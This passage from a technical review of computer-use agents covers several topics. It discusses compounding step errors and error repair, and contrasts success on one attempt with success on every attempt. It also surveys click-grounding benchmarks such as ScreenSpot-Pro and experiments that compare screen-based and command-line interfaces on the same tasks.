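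A crossover still doesn't prove that the abilities are separate. Davies calls the argument an inference to the best explanation, not the only possible one, and Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* gives an example where it goes wrong. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, while another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. It would be a mistake to conclude that people digest the two foods with separate systems, because the processes differ only in a small chemical detail. A web agent could have a similar defect. If a strong general model gives coordinates on the wrong scale, it will miss every button, even though one line of code in the harness would fix the problem.

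Neuropsychologists also assume that their patients had the same mental architecture before injury, and that injury removes parts without adding any. Two models with different training never had such a common starting point. They are more like people who developed differently. McClelland and Lupyan (2003) point out in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* that different developmental anomalies can produce contrasting deficits in a single system.

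Deliberately damaging one system also gives mixed results. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical circuit and concludes that double dissociations typically fail to reveal a system's modules. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that damaging selected circuits inside language models produced specific language deficits, but these were highly entangled with one another.

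Kadlec and van Rooij recommend looking for a stricter pattern called reversed association, which is enough to infer at least two underlying processes. The two scores must rise together in some comparisons and move in opposite directions in others. For web agents, this would mean that one model beats a second at both clicking and mathematics, while a third beats the first at clicking but loses to it at mathematics. This conclusion is still weak, because one process could be eyesight and the other could cover everything else.

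A crossover is most useful when the interface test is a whole task, such as buying tickets on unfamiliar sites. A specialist's win on that kind of test would be strong evidence against the general explanation. If the specialist wins only at pointing to named buttons, then pointing is probably a separable skill, which few people doubt.

### Compounding errors and repairs

For the prediction about longer tasks, suppose a task has n steps that must all succeed, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, regardless of what happened before. It completes the task with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, a 30-step task succeeds about 74% of the time and a 318-step task about 4% of the time. Raising p to 0.999 increases the success rate on the 318-step task to about 73%.

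*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the longest task an agent can complete with probability s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right. For a 50% chance of success, the limit is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. The agent's score on a test of single clicks would rise by less than one percentage point, but it could complete tasks ten times as long.

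People seldom get 318 steps right in a row either. They notice, for example, that the calendar shows Thursday instead of the day they wanted, and click again. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, its effective reliability per step is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, this is 1 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999, so repairing 90% of errors helps as much as making a tenth as many.

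A low score on long tasks therefore can't by itself distinguish imprecise clicking from poor checking. An agent that errs on one step in a hundred and never checks its work completes 4% of the 318-step tasks. An agent that errs on one step in ten but repairs nine out of ten errors completes the same share, though it needs to click more precisely rather than start checking. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at the individual steps or change p and r separately.

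In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured something close to r on desktop tasks that averaged more than 60 steps. They collected failed runs, restored the computer to a state up to 25 steps after the decisive error, and let the same model continue. GPT-5.5 then completed the task from 21.7% of these states and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. An r of 0.22 for all errors would raise the 4% above only to about 8%. The true r is probably higher, because the sample excludes errors that agents had already undone.

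The share also depends on the kind of error. When the six models in the experiment took over immediately after the mistake, 33 of their 48 unaided recoveries followed execution errors such as misclicks and typos, and none followed a planning error. A misclick is usually visible in the next screenshot, but a bad plan can lead to dozens of screens that look fine. Hints helped only partly. The three strongest models recovered from 18% of states without hints, 24% when told that an error had occurred, and 37% when also told where it was.

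*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found more untapped ability. The researchers pushed agents off course mid-task and checked whether the agents returned to the earlier, intact state. Agents rarely did this on their own, but their success rate rose more than tenfold when a procedure explicitly asked them to. This suggests that repair is a habit developers could train, as the narrow explanation predicts. However, the procedure also gave agents a picture of the state to restore, so they didn't have to notice the error or work out how far back to go.

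Improving p may also lower r, because the errors that disappear first are often the easy ones to catch. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes an experiment on reasoning problems in which GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model in the comparison was right 94% of the time but corrected only 16.7% of its errors. These models are old and weren't operating a screen, but the result is a reason not to treat p and r as independent.

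### Where the independence assumption breaks

The formula pⁿ assumes that every step carries the same risk of error. If an agent instead makes no errors on half of all websites and errs on 2% of steps on the other half, its average reliability per step is still 0.99. But it completes about 50% of the 318-step tasks instead of the 4% the formula predicts, and almost all of the completed tasks are on the sites where it makes no errors.

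Something like this happened in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), where agents use APIs instead of a screen. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. If success on each subtask were independent, it would pass about 0.949²⁰ ≈ 35% of chains of twenty, but it passed 72.7%. *APIFlow-Bench* suggests that a model that handles the early parts of a chain tends to handle the later ones. It also attributes the gap partly to its grading, because a chain doesn't have to pass every intermediate check that the separate subtasks do.

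Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and had them keep a running total as new words came in. The task needs no planning and almost no knowledge, yet within 15 turns the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into a model's record of its earlier answers, it made more mistakes later. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, so it may matter less for current agents.

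Finally, an error can go unnoticed for a long time before it ruins a task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, model this with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails for good with probability 0.05. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 0.25 chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that an agent doesn't have to catch an error immediately, as long as it does so before an irreversible step such as payment. Agents often have a chance to do this. Wang, Wen and colleagues used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs, and in 72% of them the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In most of those cases no agent acted on it.

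Success can therefore fall faster or more slowly than pⁿ for reasons that have little to do with general intelligence, so the prediction about longer tasks is the weakest of the five.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two agents with the same 50% success rate can behave very differently. A consistent agent completes half of the tasks every time and never completes the rest, while an erratic agent completes each task half of the time. Over ten attempts per task, the consistent agent succeeds at least once on 50% of tasks and all ten times on the same 50%. The erratic agent succeeds at least once on 99.9% of tasks and all ten times on 0.1%.

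Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task n times, counting the c successes, and averaging C(c, k)/C(n, k) over the tasks. This fraction is the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent buys the right ticket in 8 of 10 runs, its pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47%. Its pass@3 is 100%, because any three of those runs include at least one success. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, adds that pass^k predicts future attempts only if they are independent and take place under the same conditions, which a website redesign would change.

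The share of tasks an agent completes at least once can be much higher than the share it completes every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of business workflows with twenty attempts per task, Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of tasks and every time on 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time on 47.53% of tasks, the highest rate in the test. Yet according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only a single-attempt success rate, too often based on a single run.

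For a user who wants one ticket, pass^k is the more relevant measure, since the user doesn't want to buy several to get the right one. It is less clear which explanation a large gap supports. If an agent sometimes completes a task, the task isn't beyond its abilities, which seems to favour the narrow explanation. But an agent that could recognise its bad runs would redo them, so the gap may also reflect poor checking, which is central to the general explanation.

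Ambiguous instructions account for some of the gap. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to spell out what the grader would check, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. The original wording had allowed several reasonable readings, and the agent had not always followed the same one.

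## Tests of finding and clicking the right place

To test pointing on its own, researchers show a model a screenshot, describe one target on it, and ask where to click. The model doesn't have to plan anything or work out what a user wants. Models were very bad at the hardest of these tests in early 2025, but the best models now score above 90% on it.

### How a model produces coordinates

A model that accepts images cuts the screenshot into square patches, often about 14 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It processes these lists together with the instruction and outputs a position, which in many systems is ordinary text. In an example from *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes the name of an action, a left click, followed by the coordinates 10 and 20.

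Text is an awkward format for positions. The numbers 199 and 200 are neighbours on a screen but share no digits, so a model trained to predict text has to learn that they are close. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the numbers with 1,000 special symbols, one for each step of a grid, which raised average accuracy by 1.4 percentage points in one version of its model and 5.7 in another. Other systems select part of the image directly. *GUI-Actor* (2025) picks out patches, and *Seg2Click* (2026) marks every pixel where a click would work. The choice of format makes a modest difference. With the same underlying model, *Seg2Click* scored 47.0% on a hard test and *GUI-Actor* scored 42.2%.

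Large screens cause more trouble, because many models can't accept a full-size screenshot. UGround, a model that Gou and colleagues released in 2024 for finding things on screens, accepts images of up to 1344 by 1344 pixels, so the harness has to shrink a screenshot of 3840 by 2160 pixels to 35% of its width and height. A square icon 20 pixels wide is then 7 pixels wide. If patches are 14 pixels wide, the icon's area falls from about two patches to a quarter of one. A printer icon and a save icon may look the same at that size.

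The grid used for the answer is less of a problem. On this screen, one step of a 1000-step grid is 3.84 pixels, so the icon is about five steps wide. A model that aims for the centre can be off by two steps and still hit the icon, but it will miss if it is off by three steps, or 11.5 pixels.

### Looking twice

Cropping restores much of the lost detail. The model makes a rough guess from the shrunken screenshot, the harness cuts out the area around that guess at full resolution, and the model makes a second guess from the crop. A crop of 1024 by 1024 pixels fits within UGround's limit, so the icon keeps its 20 pixels. The first guess only has to land within about 500 pixels of the target in each direction.

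Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *ScreenSpot-Pro*, tried this on screenshots of professional software. OS-Atlas-7B, another model built for pointing, improved from 18.9% to 40.2%, and UGround improved from 16.5% to 28.8% with its best crop size, 768 pixels. Crop size matters because a small crop leaves out the surroundings that identify a control. OS-Atlas-7B reached only 25.1% with 512-pixel crops. Most clicks still missed at the best crop sizes, so shrinking can't have been the only problem.

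Sometimes the first guess was in the wrong window. When asked to delete a file, OS-Atlas-7B chose a tab in a code editor in the background, so the crop left out the correct target. To fix this, Li, Meng and colleagues had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, suggest where to look. It suggested the file manager's window and then the bar at the top of it, and OS-Atlas-7B chose the point to click. Together the two models scored 48.1%. GPT-4o alone scored 0.8%, so it could predict well where a delete button would be but could almost never give its coordinates.

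Similar but newer methods also help newer models. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), taking a closer look before clicking raised a Qwen3-VL model's accuracy from 14.1% to 40.6% on icons in engineering software, and from 35.8% to 67.9% on icons in office software.

### Separate grounding models

GPT-4o's weakness explains why developers built separate grounding models such as UGround. A general-purpose model plans the next step and describes the target in words, and the grounding model turns that description into coordinates. Training a grounding model takes a lot of data. According to *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version of UGround was trained on about 10 million examples. The GUI-Spotlight model reached 52.8% on Li, Meng and colleagues' test after further training on only 18,500 examples, but it started from a model that already had extensive interface training.

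Splitting the work between a planner and a grounding model can lose information. If the planner writes only "click Select" on a page of train times, even a perfect grounding model has to guess which button to click. Developers can avoid this by training one model to do both jobs. In *MMBench-GUI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) still favoured the split because general models planned well but pointed poorly, and they considered accurate pointing critical to completing whole tasks. That was reasonable for the models of mid-2025, but some general models have since become very good at pointing.

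### ScreenSpot and ScreenSpot-Pro

The standard tests descend from ScreenSpot, which *SeeClick* (2024) introduced. It has more than 600 screenshots from phones, desktop computers and websites, and 1,272 instructions such as "switch to weekly view in the calendar". Annotators drew a box around each target, and the model scores a point if its click falls inside the box. ScreenSpot-v2 fixed labelling mistakes and ambiguous instructions, but it is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes the best models. Yu and colleagues measured a score of 97.9% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026.

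ScreenSpot also made the task easier than real use by cropping many screenshots to the relevant area. Li, Meng and colleagues built ScreenSpot-Pro from whole screens, some of them two monitors wide. They recruited people with at least five years' experience in programs such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB. During their normal work, these people could press a shortcut key to freeze the screen, then draw a box around a target and write an instruction for it. At least two annotators reviewed each item. ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications and three operating systems.

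The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a 3840 by 2160 screen, 0.07% is about 5,800 pixels, the area of a button 145 pixels wide and 40 high, so the 20-pixel icon is small even for this test. Icons without a text label were at first far harder to hit than labelled controls, partly because professional programs' icons rarely appear on the web pages models learn from. OS-Atlas-7B hit 4.0% of icons and 28.1% of text targets.

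Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports 92.7% for the model without tools, and Yu and colleagues measured 93.2% for the same model. *MHVF* (2026) collects results from other papers, including some for small specialist models, and *BiGrounder* (2026) adds another specialist with 4 billion parameters.

| Model | Kind | Set-up | ScreenSpot-Pro score | Reported by |
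|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | Single look | 0.8% | Li, Meng and colleagues, January 2025 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | Specialist | Single look | 18.9% | Li, Meng and colleagues, January 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | No tools | 92.7% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | General | Repeated cropping | 87.9% | *MHVF*, October 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 (tested as Mythos, which has fewer safeguards) | General | No tools | 87.3% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
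| KV-Ground-8B | Specialist | Extra processing when used | 80.9% | *MHVF*, October 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | No tools | 76.9% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| GroundAnything (4B) | Specialist | Single look | 76.0% | Yu and colleagues, September 2026 |
| BiGrounder-4B | Specialist | Not stated | 66.6% | *BiGrounder*, November 2026 |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the same model can score very differently from one paper to another. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open general-purpose model, gets 64.5% in *BiGrounder* and 31.7% in *AutoGUIWorld* (2026). Image size, prompt wording and the format in which the model normally gives coordinates can all account for gaps like this. Yu and colleagues measured 25.4% for the large model Kimi-K3 but flagged the figure because they weren't sure their prompt suited the model.

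ScreenSpot-Pro also tests knowledge of particular programs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* that nobody can click the dodge tool in Photoshop without knowing what its icon looks like, and that many items are hard even for people. A developer can therefore raise a model's score by training it on the programs in the test. They compared ScreenSpot-Pro with UI-Vision, a test that covers other desktop programs. Many recent specialist models scored over 20 points lower on UI-Vision, while GPT-5.4 scored only 6.6 points lower. This is a reason to distrust the specialist models' highest scores, but it doesn't prove that they had adapted to ScreenSpot-Pro, because the two tests differ in other ways.

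UI-Vision remains difficult. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) explains that some UI-Vision instructions describe what a control does or where it sits relative to others. The closer-look method in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* reached 75.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro with a larger base model but only 44.7% on UI-Vision. Researchers have made pointing tests harder in other ways. *GlassGround* (2026) uses photographs of physical screens taken with wearable cameras, and it lists tests in which windows cover one another or the target appears only after some interaction.

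### Errors that depend on where the target is

A single accuracy score can hide where on the screen a model fails. *ScreenHaystack* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) pasted the same icons into 1,600 positions on ten screenshots and asked five open models to click them. Even with the same instruction and icon, each model had its own areas of the screen where it often missed. Qwen3-VL-32B was weak in a band near the middle. Its accuracy fell below 80% in 46% of positions and averaged 19% across those positions. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B fell below 80% in only 8% of positions.

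The blind zones also affected real screenshots. When the researchers shifted ScreenSpot-Pro images so that a target moved into a model's blind zone, accuracy fell by 17.6 points on average. Moving targets out of the zone raised accuracy by 8.1 points, and shifts that didn't move a target across the zone's boundary changed almost nothing.

Gaps in training data are a plausible cause. When Li, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial examples with no targets in one region of the screen, it scored 77.4% on a test covering the whole screen. Adding examples with targets moved into that region raised the score to 94.1%. Moving targets helped much less on real data. Ordinary training on a set of 100,000 clicks gave 59.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 60.4% when targets were moved at random and 61.5% when they were moved towards the blind zones.

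These errors seem unlikely to come from a lack of general intelligence, because a model that recognises a button on the left of the screen understands enough to recognise the same button on the right. However, all five models are open ones with middling scores, and the best commercial models may not have such blind zones.

### Dragging, selecting and drawing

Operating software takes more than single clicks. A user may have to select a sentence, resize a column, set a price slider, or trace the outline of a person in a photograph. Zhang and colleagues built CUActSpot, a test of 206 such actions on ordinary controls, text, tables, drawings and photographs. A drag counts as correct if its points fall in the right regions, in the right order where order matters. Some items have forbidden regions, so a model can't succeed by clicking everywhere. Three people who hadn't written the items tried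 them, and the researchers removed any that people couldn't do.

GPT-5.4 scored 63.6%, with 87.5% on tables but only 43.8% on text and 47.6% on photographs. The specialists did far worse. UGround's 7-billion-parameter version scored 6.7%. MAI-UI-8B scored 15.3% despite getting 65.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, so a model can be good at clicking small buttons but still very poor at selecting a paragraph.

This could mean that fine manipulation needs a more general ability, but the specialists may never have practised it. To find out, Zhang and colleagues generated 50 million practice examples by drawing artificial screens, whose coordinates they knew exactly, and having another AI model write instructions for them. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on these examples and some existing data. It scored 44.4% on CUActSpot, more than any other open model under 32 billion parameters. It also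 completed at least one task in 27 of the test's 33 detailed categories, though the artificial data covered only 20. Making the examples more varied helped more than adding more of them. When they trained the model further on clicks in common programs, its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 26.3% to 41.5%, but its CUActSpot score fell to 36.5%.

Other tests focus on dragging. *DragOn* (2026) covers highlighting text, selecting cells and moving sliders, and requires only the start and end points of the drag. *Beyond Clicking* (2026) tests text selection in Word, PowerPoint and PDF readers, where the target may be a few words in the middle of a dense page. A drag that ends one letter too early leaves that letter out of the selection, whereas a click can land anywhere on a button.

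Some drags require more than a start point and an endpoint. To rotate a puzzle piece until it fits, a person watches the piece and adjusts the movement along the way. *ShowUI-π* (2025) tests this continuous control with tasks that include handwriting and rotating CAPTCHAs, and trains a model to output a path instead of two points. None of these tests has targets that move by themselves, as in many games. An agent that waits several seconds between screenshots would have trouble with moving targets even if it aimed well, because it would click where the target had been.

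### What a pointing score leaves out

All these tests specify the target, so a model that can click any button on request may still pick the wrong train when it has to choose for itself. They also end with the click, so they don't measure whether the agent would notice a miss. Noticing misses matters even at very high accuracy. If GPT-6 Astra's 97.9% accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 held for every click of a booking, and misses were independent, the model would complete 30 clicks without a miss only about 53% of the time.

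In live use, it is also hard to tell whether a click missed its target. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026), in *TACTILE*, note that a click may do nothing because the screenshot was out of date, the harness converted the coordinates wrongly, or the program did not respond. They argue that failures are hard to trace because agents that work from screenshots do not separate choosing a target, acting on it and checking the result.

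Lee and colleagues trained a separate model to check an agent's aim before it clicks. The model marks the intended click on the screenshot and identifies what is underneath. Earlier checkers relied mostly on the agent's description of its plan, so they could approve a sensible plan with the wrong coordinates. With the new checker, Gemini-3-Flash completed 45.5% of tasks on a set of replica websites, up from 30.5%. The checker also kept a summary of the agent's progress and looked for other kinds of mistakes, so better aim accounts for only part of the gain.

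A model with a higher pointing score isn't necessarily the better pointer inside an agent. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 plan tasks in OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, and gave its instructions to four pointing models in turn. With GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which scored 71.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, the agent completed 37.7% of tasks. It completed 42.4% with their own model, which scored 26.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and 44.1% when GPT-5.4 did its own pointing. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage in following its own descriptions, but their model had no such advantage. These tasks evidently depended more on other skills than on finding tiny icons in engineering software.

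### Does pointing need general intelligence?

Pointing at a named target doesn't need general intelligence. Yu and colleagues' specialist model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 95.6% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 76.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. In the same comparison, Qwen3.7-Max, a general-purpose model with more than a trillion parameters, scored 81.1% and 55.1%. The larger model would presumably outperform the specialist at almost any other intellectual task. This pattern is expected if pointing is a separable skill that developers can train directly.

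Size alone also helps less than one would expect if the skill depended on general ability. *BiGrounder* reports scores on ScreenSpot-Pro of 65.2% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 64.5% for a 35-billion-parameter one. In *Seg2Click*, increasing model size from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters with the same training added 10.9 points. *AutoGUIWorld* added 25.4 points to a single model by training it on interfaces, though part of that gain may come from the model's low starting score in that set-up.

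More reasoning doesn't seem to help models that point poorly, either. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tests whether models can follow spatial descriptions of controls on a screenshot. GPT-5's score rose by 57 points when the researchers marked the elements on the image, but prompting models to reason step by step didn't help. GPT-5 could often tell which control the description meant but had trouble giving its position.

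The best evidence on the other side is that GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable general models, points more accurately than any specialist in the table. But OpenAI improved its general ability and its computer use together, so we can't tell from its score which improvement made it point better. The specialists' remaining errors probably come partly from not knowing the software, as with Photoshop's dodge tool. But a model can learn what the tool's icon looks like without being able to edit a photograph well or decide whether it needs editing.

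## Experiments that change the interface and keep the task

A model that can hit almost any named target may still fail at whole tasks, and a pointing test can't show how much of that failure the screen causes. Researchers can find out by giving a model the same task through screenshots and through an interface that is easier to handle. The replacements they have tried for screenshots include people who click on the model's behalf, lists of labelled controls, and typed commands. If the narrow explanation is right, most failures should disappear along with the screen. But the results also depend on how good the replacement is, which explains some findings that seem to contradict each other.

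### People as the agent's hands

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) gave tasks on live websites to GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepted images as well as text. In their system, SeeAct, the model looked at a screenshot and described its next step in words, such as choosing Friday in the calendar for the train errand. In one version of the experiment, a person carried out each step in the browser, which replaced the model's grounding but left the decisions to the model.

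GPT-4V completed 51.1% of the tasks when a person carried out its actions. It did considerably worse with the researchers' best automatic grounding method, so misplaced clicks were causing many of the failures. Some of the same researchers later built UGround, one of the specialised pointing models. But almost half of the tasks failed even when every click landed where the model specified, so misplaced clicks were far from the only problem.

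A human helper can also repair a vague plan without noticing. If the model writes "select the refundable ticket", the helper will probably press the right button, even though the model was supposed to work out which ticket is refundable. The 51.1% may therefore overstate what perfect aim alone would have achieved.

Having a person do the clicking would improve click accuracy much less for the best current models than for earlier ones. Newer experiments mostly change both how the agent chooses where to click and what it can see and do.

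### Adding labels to the screen

The accessibility tree, which lists a program's controls for screen readers, is an obvious supplement to a screenshot. TACTILE, a tool Liu and colleagues built for desktop agents, reads the tree on a Mac and fills gaps with text it recognises in the screenshot. It gives the agent a short list of possible targets, with each one's name, position, state and supported actions. The agent can then press a button through the operating system instead of aiming at a point on the screen.

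With TACTILE, OpenAI's coding agent Codex completed 50.0% of a set of Mac tasks within 100 steps, up from 41.1% without it. Its success rate rose from 45.2% to 55.3% in programs with good accessibility labels and from 27.8% to 33.3% in programs with poor ones.

The gain was larger in programs with better labels, as one would expect if part of the difficulty had been finding the right control. But Codex still failed at 45% of the tasks in well-labelled programs. Some of the gain may also have come from TACTILE prompting the agent to look again after each action and check that something changed.

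Liu and colleagues also tested four agents on a separate set of 96 tasks and reported gains of 2 to 11 percentage points, but these figures are biased in TACTILE's favour. The researchers ran each task once without the tool and in two ways with it, then counted the best of the three results. By this method, an agent with an independent 40% chance of success on each attempt would score 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, even if the tool did nothing.

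### The same 440 tasks by screen and by command

Many programs also accept instructions as text. An application programming interface (API) is a set of commands that a program offers to other programs, and a command-line interface (CLI) lets a person or an agent type commands instead of clicking. Neither requires the agent to find anything on a screen, so comparing how well agents do the same task with these interfaces and with screenshots should show how much the screen adds to the difficulty.

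Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, made this comparison on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. Each task had one instruction, which described the desired result without naming menus or commands. Agents started from the same files in both conditions, and the same program checked the final state. An agent passed a task only if it met every requirement, and the scores are the share of tasks passed.

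The screen agents received screenshots and could use only the mouse and keyboard. The command-line agents could use only "skills", ready-made commands for each application from a project called CLI-Anything. They could look at files but not edit them directly, and they couldn't write a program to do the task another way. Without such rules, the experiment would not reliably compare the two interfaces, because coding agents given a choice solve many supposed screen tasks by command line, as *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports. *MCPWorld* (2025), an earlier testbed with 201 tasks, controls which interface is used by running one model with the screen only, with an API only, and with both.

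The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent, GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%. That comparison favors the command line, because GPT-5.5 is the newer and stronger model. All three models tested with both interfaces scored at least 23 percentage points higher with the screen.

| Model | Screen | Original commands | Repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | Not tested |
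| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% | 69.3% |

If the screen were the main obstacle, these models should have done better without it. They didn't, because many of the commands they needed didn't exist or didn't work. In one task, the agent has to add four chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity, a sound editor. A screen agent can do this through Audacity's menus, but the command-line agents had no reliable way to create the labels, however well they understood the request. Zhou and colleagues found that the commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the grader's individual checks. They attributed 75 of the 80 failed GPT-5.5 runs they examined to missing or faulty commands.

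GPT-5.5 then repaired the commands until every check could be satisfied. With the repaired commands, it completed 69.3% of the tasks, about ten percentage points more than GPT-5.4 had completed using the screen.

The ranking flips because the screen offers more operations, but a single command, where one exists, can replace dozens of clicks. Developers put nearly everything a program can do somewhere on the screen, since their customers have no other way to reach it. A command set contains only the operations that someone has written a command for. In draw.io, a diagram editor, one task is to make a four-page diagram with labelled shapes and connecting lines. The command-line agents created the pages and shapes directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing.

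The 69.3% is better understood as an estimate of how much the gaps in the commands had lowered the score. It isn't a realistic score for an agent at work, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because the repairs used the grader's own requirements.

It also leaves 135 failed tasks that can't be due to misclicks, because the agent never clicked. Some of these failures may reflect poor planning, but others probably arise because replacing a screen with commands adds some difficulties while removing others. When a person creates an object through a menu, the program gives it a default name and settings. An agent that creates the same object by command often has to supply these itself, and it may guess wrong.

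The Chrome browser tasks are the closest to operating websites, and the repairs made no difference on them. GPT-5.5 completed 6 of the 17 tasks (35.3%) both before and after the repairs, while GPT-5.4 completed 15 (88.2%) with the screen. The sample is small, but it gives no evidence that the screen is what makes browser tasks hard.

### Telling the agent which menus to use

Zhou and colleagues also kept the screen but changed the instructions, writing out the procedure for 176 tasks, including which menu to open, what to do in each dialog, and how to save. If GPT-5.4 had been failing because it couldn't plan the steps, these instructions should have helped a lot.

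Its success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, a net gain of one task, because knowing the route rarely turned a failure into a success. The route did save it some searching, and it finished in 315 seconds on average instead of 397.

This result is some evidence against part of the general explanation. Yu Su argues that an agent must infer the hidden program behind an interface, and a written procedure supplies much of that knowledge. GPT-5.4 either already knew the procedure or couldn't carry it out even when told. The remaining possible causes of failure are aiming, keeping track of what it had done, and checking the result. Since aiming is part of the narrow explanation and checking is part of the general one, the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

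It also fits poorly with how Zhou and colleagues classified GPT-5.4's failures. In a sample of 80 failed runs, they attributed 61.3% to errors in the sequence of operations, such as skipping a confirmation or stopping too early, and 38.7% to not finding the right control. Written procedures address both problems directly, yet they hardly helped. Perhaps the agents understood the long sequences but lost their place in them. Zhou and colleagues warn that the two kinds of failure often occur together and that the percentages are only a rough guide.

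### Better and worse commands

The quality of a command interface can matter as much as whether the agent has one. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) removed the screen and compared old and new releases of the same applications. Agents had to complete 255 tasks through whatever programming interface each release offered, while the tasks, agents and grading stayed the same.

The newest release beat the oldest in all 12 combinations of model and application. In QGIS, a mapping program, the success rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 33% to 65% between versions 3.10 and 3.44. (Wu and colleagues counted a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded, so these scores are pass@3.)

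In one task, the agent has to make a map that colours countries by economic output, in bands of equal width. With the old interface, it had to work out eleven bands and build them through a long chain of poorly documented calls, and it failed after 33 turns. The new interface has a single operation that takes the width of a band and creates them all. This reduced the planning the task required, and the same agent succeeded in 11 turns.

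Wu and colleagues also tried CLI-Anything, the project that supplied the commands in *GUI vs. CLI*. On a larger set of 368 tasks, an agent using it succeeded 17.4% of the time. The same agent reached 68.5% with the applications' own programming interfaces and 74.5% with commands that Wu and colleagues had generated and tested. This supports the view that CLI-Anything limited the command-line agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The prediction about replacing the screen with code is also vaguer than it looks, because the same agent can score 17% or 75% depending on which code it gets.

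### Which tasks suit both interfaces

Which interface does better can also depend on the choice of tasks. *OpenComputer* (2026), from which Zhou and colleagues took many of their tasks, compares screen and command-line agents on 343 tasks that could in principle be done from the command line. Using the screen, GPT-5.4 passed 75.2% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0%. Both beat Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used the command line and finished about twice as fast as GPT-5.4. But according to Zhou and colleagues, the original instructions were step-by-step directions for using the screen, which may have made the tasks harder for a command-line agent.

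*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports the opposite result for phones. On 45 tasks, all three command-line agents beat all three screen agents and needed about half as many steps. The largest gap, about 52 points, was on tasks that involve totalling or ranking many items. This makes sense because a program can sort a thousand messages in an instant, while a screen agent has to scroll through them and remember what it saw. However, the researchers chose tasks that favour the command line, and they call the set the "CLI-Advantage Suite". The screen agents were also modest-sized open models, while at least one command-line agent used GPT-5.3 Codex, a much stronger model.

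A fairer test offers the same operations in both forms. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) did this with Google's Gemini Flash models in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*. They built four applications in which an agent moves through simulated buildings or marks objects in 3D scans and videos. The agent could perform each operation either by clicking the controls or by calling it in text.

| Task | Text commands | Screen |
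|---|---|---|
| Following directions through a building | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Finding a destination by talking to a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Marking a part of an object in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Marking moving objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

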